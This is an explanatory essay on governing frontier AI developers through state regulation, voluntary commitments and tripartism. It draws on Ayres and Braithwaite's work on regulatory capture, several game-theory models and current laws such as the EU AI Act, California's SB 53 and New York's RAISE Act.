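# Tripartite governance of frontier AI by states, developers and organised civil society

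## Three ways to constrain frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. There are few of them, mostly because training costs so much. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points to the computing resources that large models require. The Chinese startup DeepSeek fine-tuned models far more cheaply than its Western rivals, but only the largest companies could bear the full cost of development. A government therefore deals with a handful of rich firms, and it cannot easily close one down and send the customers elsewhere.

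The developers also know more about their models than any regulator does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies annually on what they disclose, gives an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The companies are most secretive about their training data and the computing power they use for training. The scoring criteria changed between the two editions, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall. Still, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. A regulator with legal powers can obtain information that the public cannot, but only if it knows what to ask for.

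A state that hosts frontier AI developers also has a motive to regulate them leniently. The US government's AI Action Plan, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Other states have less control over the developers. Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* describes regulators in such states as always chasing systems they did not build.

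There are three broad ways to constrain frontier AI developers. One is state-only regulation, in which public authorities make and enforce the rules and outside groups have no part in enforcement or negotiation. For example, a government inspector checks whether a petrol pump delivers the litre it charges for, and the motorist can do little except complain. *Of Manners Gentle* (Grabosky and Braithwaite, 1986) mentions that the Australian Capital Territory had two inspectors for this work, and that a survey there found 32 per cent of pumps giving short measure.

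A voluntary commitment is a promise by a developer that no authority can enforce as law. If a supermarket misses its deadline for halving plastic packaging, shoppers can complain or go elsewhere, but nobody can fine the shop. The White House's AI accord of September 2026 is a voluntary commitment. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

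Tripartism brings in a third party, a public interest group, which can be any organisation that defends the interest a law exists to protect, such as a union or an environmental, consumer or AI safety group. The group has access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the same legal right to enforce the law in court, known as standing. In a nursing home, an elected residents' council would see the inspector's report, sit in on the meeting where the home agrees what to fix, and take the home to court if the inspector let the matter drop. The example comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. The book is still the main source for the idea of tripartism.

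### Persuasion first, with punishment in reserve

Tripartism is one part of responsive regulation, a theory which holds that a regulator should begin with persuasion, then escalate or relax according to how the firm behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite were trying to move beyond an old dispute between people who think companies obey only under threat and people who think persuasion is enough. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing managers in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and had found both kinds of motive, often in the same person. Some nursing homes agreed to expensive changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Their managers said they did so because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

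A regulator that only persuades will fail to constrain firms motivated by profit. But relying mostly on punishment insults managers who meant to comply and leads firms to share methods of legal resistance. Punishment is also slow and expensive. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

Their answer is the enforcement pyramid, a ranked set of responses running from frequent persuasion at the base to rare, severe sanctions at the top. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, closing the plant or suspending its licence, and finally revoking the licence permanently. When the firm complies, the regulator moves back down the pyramid. The severe sanctions have most of their effect without being used, because a manager who knows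 they exist has a reason to comply at the persuasion stage.

The middle steps matter as much as the top one. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls such a gap between a warning and the next available sanction a "broken pyramid". He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, which puts compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments between a warning and a prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite also draw a pyramid for whole industries. Its base is self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The top two levels are direct commands, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment.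 In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) applies the pyramid to AI, with tools that range from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial.

Lawyers have a serious objection to this approach. Two firms can commit the same breach, and one gets advice while the other is prosecuted, depending on how the regulator judged their attitude. Scott thinks regulators can answer this objection by publishing their enforcement policies and what they do under them, though this makes their discretion visible without removing it.

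### The trouble with friendly inspectors

Persuasion depends on repeated contact between inspector and firm. An inspector who returns regularly learns whether the firm keeps its promises, and managers who expect the inspector back have a reason to keep them. This contact can also lead to capture, in which a regulator (or a public interest group) comes to weigh the regulated firm's interests as its own. At worst it leads to bribery, since people who meet often can gradually test each other's willingness at little risk. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of police corruption, which occurs in the squads that deal with gambling, prostitution and drugs, where the same officers meet the same lawbreakers for years, and is much less common among officers who chase burglars.

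Their main evidence is the Australian study in which the petrol pumps appear. Grabosky and Braithwaite interviewed senior officers of 96 regulatory agencies in 1984, from the Reserve Bank to the mine inspectorates, coded each agency on 127 variables, and measured toughness by convictions over three years. A third of the agencies had not prosecuted at all in that time. They had the powers to act, and 77 per cent could enter private premises without a warrant, which the police could not do. Most of the explanations the researchers tested, such as the politics of the state government or the age of the agency, did not predict convictions, but the agency's closeness to the firms did.

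| Closer to the firms | Median convictions | Further from the firms | Median convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 client companies | 0 | Over 1,000 client companies | 30.5 |
| One industry | 2.5 | Several industries | 10.5 |
| Same inspectors regularly see the same firms | 0.5 | No ongoing relationship | 15.0 |
| Over half of inspectors come from the industry | 1.5 | Under a quarter do | 10.0 |

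Not all of these findings hold up once other factors are controlled for. The effect of inspectors' industry background disappeared when Grabosky and Braithwaite controlled for agency size, and they counted this as evidence against capture theories. The effect of regular contact disappeared when they controlled for the size of the firms. Among agencies that regulated small or mixed firms, those in regular contact won a median of 35.5 convictions per 100 staff, almost the same as the 37 won by those without it. The overall gap came from sixteen agencies that dealt mainly with big business, all of which were in regular contact with their firms and whose median was 0.2. Only the effect of the number of client companies held up well under every control. Ayres and Braithwaite list the four findings in their 1992 book without these corrections.

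This study cannot show whether the Reserve Bank never prosecuted the trading banks because its officers knew the bankers too well or because the banks were too powerful to take on. Grabosky and Braithwaite suspected some of each. A low conviction count could result from capture or from successful friendly persuasion, and the study has no good measure of whether the firms behaved any better. The evidence on corruption itself is weaker still. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a companion analysis that found corruption more likely in agencies that both kept close ties with an industry and regularly punished it, but they call the data highly speculative.

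Both explanations lead to the same conclusion for frontier AI. A regulator would deal with a few very large firms in one industry, and its staff would meet the same people repeatedly. None of the nine agencies with fifty or fewer client companies had won a conviction. The one agency with a clear policy of pursuing big companies first, the Trade Practices Commission, had recently lost a case against Australia's largest transport firms. The legal costs exceeded its annual budget, and it decided not to appeal.

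Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating their inspectors or by narrowing their discretion with detailed rules. Both can work, but they remove the advantages of regulating by persuasion. A new inspector has no relationship with the firm to draw on, and an inspector bound by detailed rules cannot accept a cheaper or better fix that the rules don't mention. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the long relationships and wide discretion, and to guard against capture by including a third party in dealings between regulator and firm.

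### What the third party gets

They define tripartism by three rights for a public interest group. The group and all its members can see all the information available to the regulator, the group can take part in negotiations when the firm and the agency make a deal, and it has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. These rights depend on one another. Without the information, the group would seldom know what to sue about, and it would have to rely on the regulator to act if it had no power to do so itself.

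Workplace safety is the simplest example. When a government inspector visits a unionised factory, an elected health and safety representative goes round with the inspector on the same terms as the company's own safety officer. The representative can ask questions at the closing meeting, where the inspector goes over the findings, and receives the written report and copies of any later letters. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and accepts a promise to repair it, the representative may think the inspector should have shut it down or prosecuted. The representative can then pursue that action with the same legal standing as the inspector. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along these lines, with minor variations. The inspector can stay on good terms with the managers for years because someone who would be harmed by a bad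 bargain is there when they make it.

A union in this position is defending its own members, and Ayres and Braithwaite do not object to that. They want whichever group can best contest the public interest in a given law. They suggest that an association of car rental firms might do this for the quality of cars, or flour millers for the price of wheat. But they say tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and that legal rights alone will not fix this.

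### How far the claim goes

Both in the book and in their earlier article *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as "purely theoretical". They gave plausible reasons why a third party might allow cooperation without capture, but they had no proposal ready for use and admitted they had said nothing about its costs. They left it to local research to work out, for example, whether Victoria's 14,000 workplace safety representatives or its 200 government inspectors gave better value. They hoped public interest groups would become credible watchdogs, but did not expect them to become the equals of industry and government. Scott adds that officials and scholars were slower to take up the role the book gave to everyone else than its ideas about the state, so direct tests of the full arrangement are likely to be scarce.

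They also proposed tripartism mainly as a way to carry out laws that legislatures have already settled. They thought that extending it to writing rules might have merit, but that participation by a single chosen group would then be too narrow. This limit hardly matters in a factory, where the law on machine guards already exists and the argument is about whether the firm has obeyed it.

Tripartism gives a group the same standing as the regulator under a statute, so where no statute requires a frontier AI developer to do something, neither can go to court over it. A group admitted to the White House talks on the accord could take part but would have nothing to enforce. The right to information has the same weakness, because it gives the group access to the regulator's files, which will contain little if no law requires the developer to supply information. Most existing AI laws are new, and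 somebody still has to decide what an adequate safety test is. Agencies and developers will work out much of this in their dealings with each other, which makes enforcement hard to distinguish from rule-writing, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought that including only one group in rule-writing was not enough.

They do touch on cases where the law has fallen behind technology. They argue that if the state wants a higher standard than the statute contains, a public interest group in the negotiation will pull the outcome towards that standard. This helps only if the state wants the higher standard, and a government that believes it is in a race for dominance may not.

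## How a third party changes the incentives of regulator and firm

The case for a third party starts from a game between just the regulator and the firm. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) asked why firms do not exploit a lenient regulator. He modelled their dealings as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The firm can comply or evade. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting any fix that works, or enforce the rules to the letter.

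Scholz illustrated the game with two pollution cases from California. In one district, a firm and its regulator agreed on changes to the production process that cut emissions further than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost less. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in expensive legal battles, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. In the other two outcomes, which are hypothetical, the firm misleads a trusting regulator about its emissions, or the regulator accepts the new process and then demands the scrubber as well. Scholz's figures are rough estimates, so the table also gives simpler payoffs with the same ranking.

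| Firm | Regulator | Firm's yearly cost (Scholz) | Pollution removed (Scholz) | Firm's payoff, simplified | Regulator's payoff, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Flexible | $2 million | 100 tons | 3 (R) | 3 (R) |
| Complies | Strict | $4 million | 125 tons | 0 (S) | 5 (T) |
| Evades | Flexible | $1 million | 50 tons | 5 (T) | 0 (S) |
| Evades | Strict | $3 million | 75 tons | 1 (P) | 1 (P) |

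The letters T, R, P and S stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. If the two sides meet only once, the firm does better by evading, because it gets 5 instead of 3 from a flexible regulator and 1 instead of 0 from a strict one. The regulator faces the same payoffs and does better by being strict. Each side therefore gets 1, when both could have had 3. The firm and regulator who cooperated in California were well aware of the risk of cooperating. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the regulator would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

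Cooperation becomes possible when the regulator and the firm expect to meet again. Scholz's regulator plays tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict if the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Tit-for-tat consistently did well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies submitted by game theorists.

Whether tit for tat works on a firm depends on how much the firm cares about the next round. The discount parameter, δ, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, combining the ordinary cost of waiting for money with the chance that there will be another round. A firm that always complies receives R every round, worth R/(1−δ) in total. A firm that always evades receives T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is worth more if δ > (T−R)/(T−P), which is 0.5 with the simplified payoffs. A firm could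 also alternate between evading and complying, collecting T, S, T, S and so on. Complying beats that only if δ > (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3 with the same payoffs. Axelrod proved that if neither of these strategies does better than complying, no other strategy does, so δ has to be above 2/3. At 0.6, complying is worth 7.5, constant evasion 6.5 and alternating 7.8, so the firm alternates.

Scholz estimated δ at about 0.8 from the cost of capital for an average industrial company, and he assumed another round was almost certain. If managers thought there was a one in five chance that the legislature would repeal the law before the next inspection, δ would fall to 0.64 and tit-for-tat would fail. A violation that does irreversible harm may also leave no later round in which to punish it.

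The regulator can lower the threshold by making cooperation more valuable to the firm. In Scholz's hypothetical workplace safety case, the threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.23 when flexible treatment saved the firm a tenth of its costs, so flexibility is much of the firm's reason to comply.

### When the regulator starts to care about the firm

Scholz treated public interest groups as part of the background, along with courts and politicians. Ayres and Braithwaite made them players in the game, but first they modeled capture as a weight, α, which runs from 0, for a regulator that ignores the firm's interests, to 1, for a regulator that has adopted them completely. The regulator's payoff becomes α times the firm's payoff plus (1−α) times its own original payoff.

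When a firm evades the law, an uncaptured regulator gets 0 from tolerating the violation and 1 from enforcing the law, so it enforces. Capture gives the regulator a share α in the firm's gain, which makes tolerating the violation worth 5α. Enforcing is still worth 1, because both sides then get 1, so the regulator tolerates the violation once α exceeds 0.2. In general, this threshold is (P−S)/(T−S).

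An uncaptured regulator is tempted to over-enforce against a firm that complies, because doing so is worth 5 to it instead of 3. A captured regulator also counts the firm's loss, so over-enforcing is worth only 5(1−α) to it. Once α exceeds 0.4, or (T−R)/(T−S) in general, the regulator leaves the complying firm alone. These two changes produce three forms of capture.

| Form of capture | Before | After | Firm | Rest of society | Total |
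|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Both cooperate | Firm evades, regulator tolerates it | 3 to 5 | 3 to 0 | 6 to 5 |
| Zero-sum | Firm evades, regulator is strict | Firm evades, regulator tolerates it | 1 to 5 | 1 to 0 | 2 to 5 |
| Efficient | Firm evades, regulator is strict | Both cooperate | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 |

"Zero-sum" is an awkward name, since the total here rises from 2 to 5. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the total could rise or fall, but they expect it to fall in many real cases, because a community usually loses more from tolerated pollution than the polluter gains. They also object that this form of capture rewards cheats over firms that obey the law.

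Some forms of capture can make society better off because the regulator's original payoffs leave out the firm, which is also part of society. When Scholz's regulator demands a scrubber on top of a process that already works, it counts the extra 25 tons of pollution removed but ignores the extra $2 million the firm has to spend. A regulator with a little sympathy for the firm counts both. Once it stops over-enforcing, the firm can comply without fear of exploitation, and both sides escape the legal battle.

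With the simplified payoffs, however, no firm would seek efficient capture. The regulator begins to tolerate violations when α reaches 0.2 but doesn't stop over-enforcing until 0.4, and a firm that can evade freely will do so. Between those values, the regulator tolerates evasion while still treating compliant firms harshly. Efficient capture is possible only if P−S is greater than T−R. If R were 4 and P were 2, the thresholds would swap, and a firm that raised α to 0.3 by lobbying would face a regulator that punished evasion without over-enforcing against compliant firms. *Tripartism* adds that mild capture can also help when the players meet repeatedly. With the original payoffs and α at 0.15, the regulator still punishes evasion, but the δ it needs to keep cooperating falls from 0.67 to 0.56.

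Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep efficient capture and eliminate the two harmful kinds. They hoped that a regulatory agency's culture could help, if colleagues disapproved both of officials who hounded cooperative firms and of officials who let cheats off. They also thought that firms would find it cheaper to lobby a regulator to be fair than to lobby it to favour them unfairly. But *Tripartism* acknowledges that in many fields the regulator gains nothing by over-enforcing, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected failure to punish evasion to be the more common problem. The Australian agencies that had gone three years without a prosecution are consistent with that expectation. If it is correct, efficient capture has little to contribute in practice, and the value of a third party depends on whether it stops the harmful kinds.

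### The price of capturing everyone

In the model, a firm captures a guardian by lobbying, which covers writing submissions, befriending officials and, at worst, paying bribes. Suppose it costs 2 to raise one guardian's α to 0.2. A firm in a legal battle with its regulator gets 1, and it would get 5 if the regulator tolerated its violations. Capturing the regulator would therefore give the firm a net gain of 2, since it would spend 2 to get 4 more.

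If two public interest groups can also enforce the law, any one of the three guardians can take the firm to court. Each group has the same payoffs as the uncaptured regulator. The firm's success depends on the guardian it has captured least, so it must capture all three. That costs 6 for a gain of 4, so a rational firm doesn't try. With only one group, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest version of tripartism, capture costs 4 and the firm only breaks even.

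A group can also act on the regulator instead of the firm, by making trouble for officials who fail to punish firms that cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite cite simulations by Axelrod in which compliance became far more stable when players punished anyone who failed to punish cheating.

They give two reasons why the arithmetic may understate the effect. The first is contestability, meaning that if the leaders of every existing group sold out, members could vote them out or leave and found a new group, so the firm could never be sure it had finished paying bribes. The second is that some people cannot be bought. No company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. The more groups there are, the likelier it is that one of them will refuse, which would waste everything the firm has spent on bribing the others.

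But this deterrent weakens as the firm's potential gain grows. Suppose that skipping a safety test let a frontier AI developer release a model months before its rivals, and that this was worth 40 instead of 4. At a cost of 2 per guardian, it would take nineteen groups alongside the regulator just to make the developer break even. The deterrent also weakens if guardians stay captured without further payment, because the firm then collects its 4 every round, not just once as the argument assumes. When δ is 0.6, those gains are worth 10 in total, so capturing all three guardians for 6 would be profitable.

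### The group that always wants a fight

Any one guardian can stop a corrupt bargain or wreck an honest one. With the simplified payoffs, a group that takes a complying firm to court gets 5 instead of 3. If each guardian independently has a nine in ten chance of resisting that temptation, the chance that all of them resist is 73 per cent with three guardians and 35 per cent with ten.

A firm that expects a lawsuit however it behaves has little reason to comply. Scholz had already found something similar with only two players. In his workplace safety case, the threshold for δ rose from 0.67 to 0.92 when the regulator got better at monitoring firms that were already cooperating. Freedom from close supervision is part of a firm's reward for complying, and a third party with access to everything could take it away.

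Ayres and Braithwaite's main worry about their own proposal was the overzealous group. Campaigners may care about being seen as fearless, a union leader can win more votes with a glorious defeat than with a quiet settlement, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Some leaders are working for a political party or for their own careers in one. A later study by Scholz also seemed to count against the proposal. It compared workplace safety enforcement across thirty-four American states and found it less effective at preventing injuries where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite were not persuaded, because the study measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker. Bad enforcement could cause complaints, and a right to complain is very different from a seat in the negotiations.

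Their reply is that groups become zealots because they are shut out. Part of the argument is mathematical and concerns information. Suppose a group doesn't know whether the firm is complying and assigns probability β to compliance. Its expected payoff is βT + (1−β)P = 1 + 4β if it goes to court, and βR + (1−β)S = 3β if it holds back. Going to court is better by 1 + β, so the group prefers confrontation whatever it believes about the firm.

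In a single round, even a fully informed group would prefer confrontation, because its payoff is 5 rather than 3 if the firm complies and 1 rather than 0 if the firm evades. Ignorance matters over repeated rounds, because a group that can't tell compliance from evasion can't play tit-for-tat, rewarding one and punishing the other. Ayres and Braithwaite also make this argument, which is stronger than the single-round one. Suppose a group alone decides whether to enforce, acts on its best guess each round, and guesses wrong a fraction e of the time. Complying then earns the firm 3(1−e) and evading earns it 1 + 4e, so the firm does better by evading once the group is wrong more than two times in seven. A group with the regulator's files should make fewer mistakes. But the standard for AI safety tests is still unsettled, so a group could misjudge a developer that often even with the files.

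The rest of Ayres and Braithwaite's reply draws on the political scientist Murray Edelman's idea that scattered interests, such as consumers, tend to get symbolic rewards while concentrated ones get real benefits. A group may celebrate a new law and discover ten years later that nobody has enforced it. Leaders who can't deliver results offer their members symbolic victories instead. If the group had real influence, members who could see what cooperation was winning them would have a reason to replace leaders who preferred a fight. Going to court would also become a last resort, as it is for most regulators, because it is expensive and leaves the decision to a judge. A zealot who did sue would have to persuade the judge against the evidence of both the firm and the regulator.

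The theory is plausible but has little support. Ayres and Braithwaite's examples of powerful groups that prefer cooperation are the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, which may have become powerful partly because they were willing to cooperate. They are also unions, whose members lose their jobs if the firm closes, while an AI safety group's members have no such stake in the developer. Ayres and Braithwaite offer no case of a combative group that became less combative once it had information and a seat in negotiations.

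### Three assumptions about the guardians

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* (1993) objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take seriously enough "the subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups", and concludes that their reforms are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better. The objection has force against their model because the model includes only one kind of influence, the firm spending money on one guardian at a time, and assumes that each guardian otherwise shares the law's aims.

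The rise in the cost of capture from 2 to 6 depends on the assumption that the firm must capture each guardian separately. If both groups depended on the same donor, and the firm could win over that donor for 1, capturing everyone would cost 3 and would be worthwhile for the firm. The same would be true if the groups hired from the same few companies or relied on the same experts. The number of independent guardians determines the cost of capture, so it matters a great deal whether the groups that work on AI are independent of one another. Contestability helps only if a new group can get money and expertise from sources the existing groups don't depend on.

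The model also assumes that someone has to pay for capture, which Ayres and Braithwaite themselves doubt. Regulators often go easy on firms because they want a quiet working life, and people in a capitalist society may come to see the interests of business as their own without any lobbying. If capture costs nothing, having three guardians instead of one does not make it more expensive.

A third party can still help when an inspector is lenient out of friendliness with the firm's managers, because an outside campaigner has no need to stay on good terms with them. It helps much less against a belief that everyone shares. If the regulator and both groups thought that delaying a developer would hand the lead to a rival country, all three would tolerate the same violations, and the developer would not have to spend anything to win them over.

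Firms can also get around the tripartite model by appealing to the inspector's supervisor or to a minister. The group's separate right to sue is useful here because a minister can't stop the group from suing, even after calling off the inspector.

Ayres and Braithwaite's second argument does not assume that the group shares the statute's aims. They treat enforcement as a bargain. Suppose the law requires a standard of 100, the firm holds out for 80 and the regulator asks for 100. The firm and regulator settle on something like 90, below the legal standard. A group that demands 120 pulls the result back towards 100. Ayres and Braithwaite calculate that the group would have to demand more than 140, and be as powerful as the firm, before the result ended up further from the law than it was without the group. They think this very unlikely, since groups are seldom as powerful as the industries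 they oppose.

A group that makes extreme demands may bring the outcome closer to what the law requires, as long as the outcome can fall between the parties' demands. This is often possible with a limit on emissions. It is harder when the question is whether a developer may release a model at all, because the answer is yes or no and one side gets all of what it demanded.

### Activists who cannot be bought

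Later economists modelled groups much less reasonable than Ayres and Braithwaite hoped for. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) begins with the dispute over the Brent Spar, an oil platform that Shell wanted to dispose of in 1995. The British government approved Shell's plan, which relied on an estimate that 50 tonnes of oil remained on board. Greenpeace put the figure at 5,500 tonnes and called a boycott, and Shell gave in. Later audits found 75 to 100 tonnes, far below Greenpeace's figure, and the result was wasteful.

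Daubanes and Rochet asked whether activists like these could still do good when industry has captured the regulator. Their activists have no legal powers, know less than the regulator, and refuse to compromise once they think a project is harmful enough. In the model, removing a platform costs the firm money and benefits society, and the regulator gives extra weight to the firm's costs. If removal costs 10 and the regulator counts this as 15, then without activists or a subsidy to the firm, it orders removal only when the benefit is at least 15. A platform whose removal would bring a benefit of 12 stays in place, even though that benefit exceeds the actual cost.

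If activists can see the true benefit of removal and will start a boycott whenever it reaches 12, the regulator orders removal at 12 itself, because it knows that the firm would give in to a boycott and that the boycott would do damage first. The threat alone makes a captured regulator behave like a less captured one. But if the activists would boycott at a benefit of 8, the regulator orders removals that cost 10 and bring a benefit of only 8 or 9. Activists improve matters when their threshold is close to the real cost, their information is fairly good and their campaigns do little collateral damage.

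Daubanes and Rochet's model weakens Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a group must be reasonable for tripartism to work, since its activists are useful partly because nobody can buy them off. It strengthens another part of their case, because in both models the mere threat of action by a third party changes the regulator's decisions. Neither model answers the 1993 objection. Daubanes and Rochet assume that industry cannot manipulate the activists, and they admit that their results would suffer if it could. Their activists also put less pressure on the regulator if they trust it enough to treat its inaction as evidence that the harm is small.

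Heyes and Oestreich (2017), in *The Optimal NGO Chief*, found a different problem that arises even when nobody has captured the regulator. Their model has no fines. The regulator decides how often to inspect, the NGO decides how much public anger to stir up, and a firm complies if complying costs less than the chance of exposure multiplied by the size of the scandal. The regulator wants the best result for society, including the firms, and pays for inspections.

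When public anger is weak, an increase in it makes inspections more worthwhile, so the regulator inspects more. Beyond a certain point, the regulator can get enough compliance with fewer inspections, so it cuts back. In the special case that Heyes and Oestreich solve, the regulator catches 40 per cent of violators when the penalty from public anger is 0.25, 50 per cent when it is 0.5, and 40 per cent again when it is 1. The group's extra pressure still raises the share of firms that comply, from 10 to 25 to 40 per cent, but compliance would rise further if the regulator kept up its inspections.

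A regulator with a small budget may leave some of its work to civil society groups. Calculations of the risk of capture leave this out when they hold the vigilance of existing guardians fixed as another is added. In Heyes and Oestreich's model, a regulator that does less also weakens the groups, because they can shame only the firms that it has exposed.

In the model, donors also have a reason to support a group that does not share their values. Suppose a donor cares only about the environment and the public is easily roused. A fierce group would lead the regulator to cut its inspections, so the donor does better by backing a group with more sympathy for business, which spends less on campaigning and leaves the regulator to do more. When the public is hard to rouse, pressure from the group encourages the regulator to inspect more, and many donors do better by backing a group fiercer than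 they are. A group's demands may therefore reflect its donors' tactics as well as their convictions, and can exceed or fall short of what the statute requires even if no one in the industry has spent money to influence the group.

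## What state rules and voluntary commitments achieve without a third party

A public interest group can wreck an honest bargain as easily as a corrupt one, so it is worth including only if regulators and developers do badly without it. Economists have tested state inspection and voluntary commitments far more thoroughly than anyone has tested tripartism. They have found good results for ordinary state inspection and mixed results for voluntary commitments, depending partly on what the firms promised.

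### Random inspections in California

Safety inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Inspections can look useless because these workplaces tend to have high injury rates, or effective because injury rates tend to fall after a spike even without an inspection. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random, which avoids both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have inspected but didn't.

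The inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the others. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also detected no harm to jobs, payroll or sales, although its estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 per cent. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated that an inspection prevented very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over five years, about a tenth of the average firm's annual payroll.

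The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because the logs firms keep for inspectors are unreliable. An inspection often makes a firm keep its log properly, which looks like a rise in injuries. Levine told Congress that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Judging an AI law by the number of incidents developers report will present the same difficulty.

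A later trial tested a federal inspection programme. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder, describes the programme as large and aimed at the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same three researchers found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 per cent.

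This is strong evidence that a state can make firms safer by enforcing its own rules. The two figures may understate the benefit because neither includes firms that became safer for fear of an inspection. California lets a workers' representative accompany the inspector, so some of these inspections may have included a third party, but probably not many, since the firms in the Californian study had only 34 employees on average.

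Frontier AI differs from these workplaces in important ways. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and the law already requires one. A firm with 34 employees cannot outspend the state in court, as a frontier developer might. Researchers could measure the effect of inspections only because injuries are common. Laws on frontier AI largely address disasters that have not happened yet, so a regulator could fail for years without any change in the statistics.

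Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why frontier models are harder to inspect than other products. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, and patents oblige many inventors to publish how their technology works. Frontier developers, however, protect their methods as trade secrets, and academic researchers cannot reproduce the largest models for experiments. Even the developers don't know why their models behave as they do. Hadfield proposes that developers register each model before selling it, telling the government in confidence how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know about. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, so the government could quickly take a model off the market by suspending its registration.

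### What the law now requires of frontier developers

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that demand much of this information and attach duties to it.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Model trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
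| Central duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, to protect the models from theft and to report serious incidents. The Act is vague about how, so independent experts drafted a more detailed code of practice in consultation with companies and civil society. A developer that signs the code writes a safety and security framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. The framework must cover four dangers: cyberattacks,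 harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report showing that the risks are acceptable under the framework. The code also calls for outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a developer can show that a model is similar to one already known to be safe.

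Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The best-known delay to the Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, concerns "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring and would not change the duties on frontier models.

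SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for such risks, what it does when it finds them and how it guards its models against theft. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and summarise for the state the risks from models it uses only internally. The law forbids false statements about these risks and protects employees who report them.

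New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed this ban and replaced much of the text with California's. The amended law still goes further than California's in a few places, such as the 72-hour deadline and a new supervisory office in the state's financial regulator.

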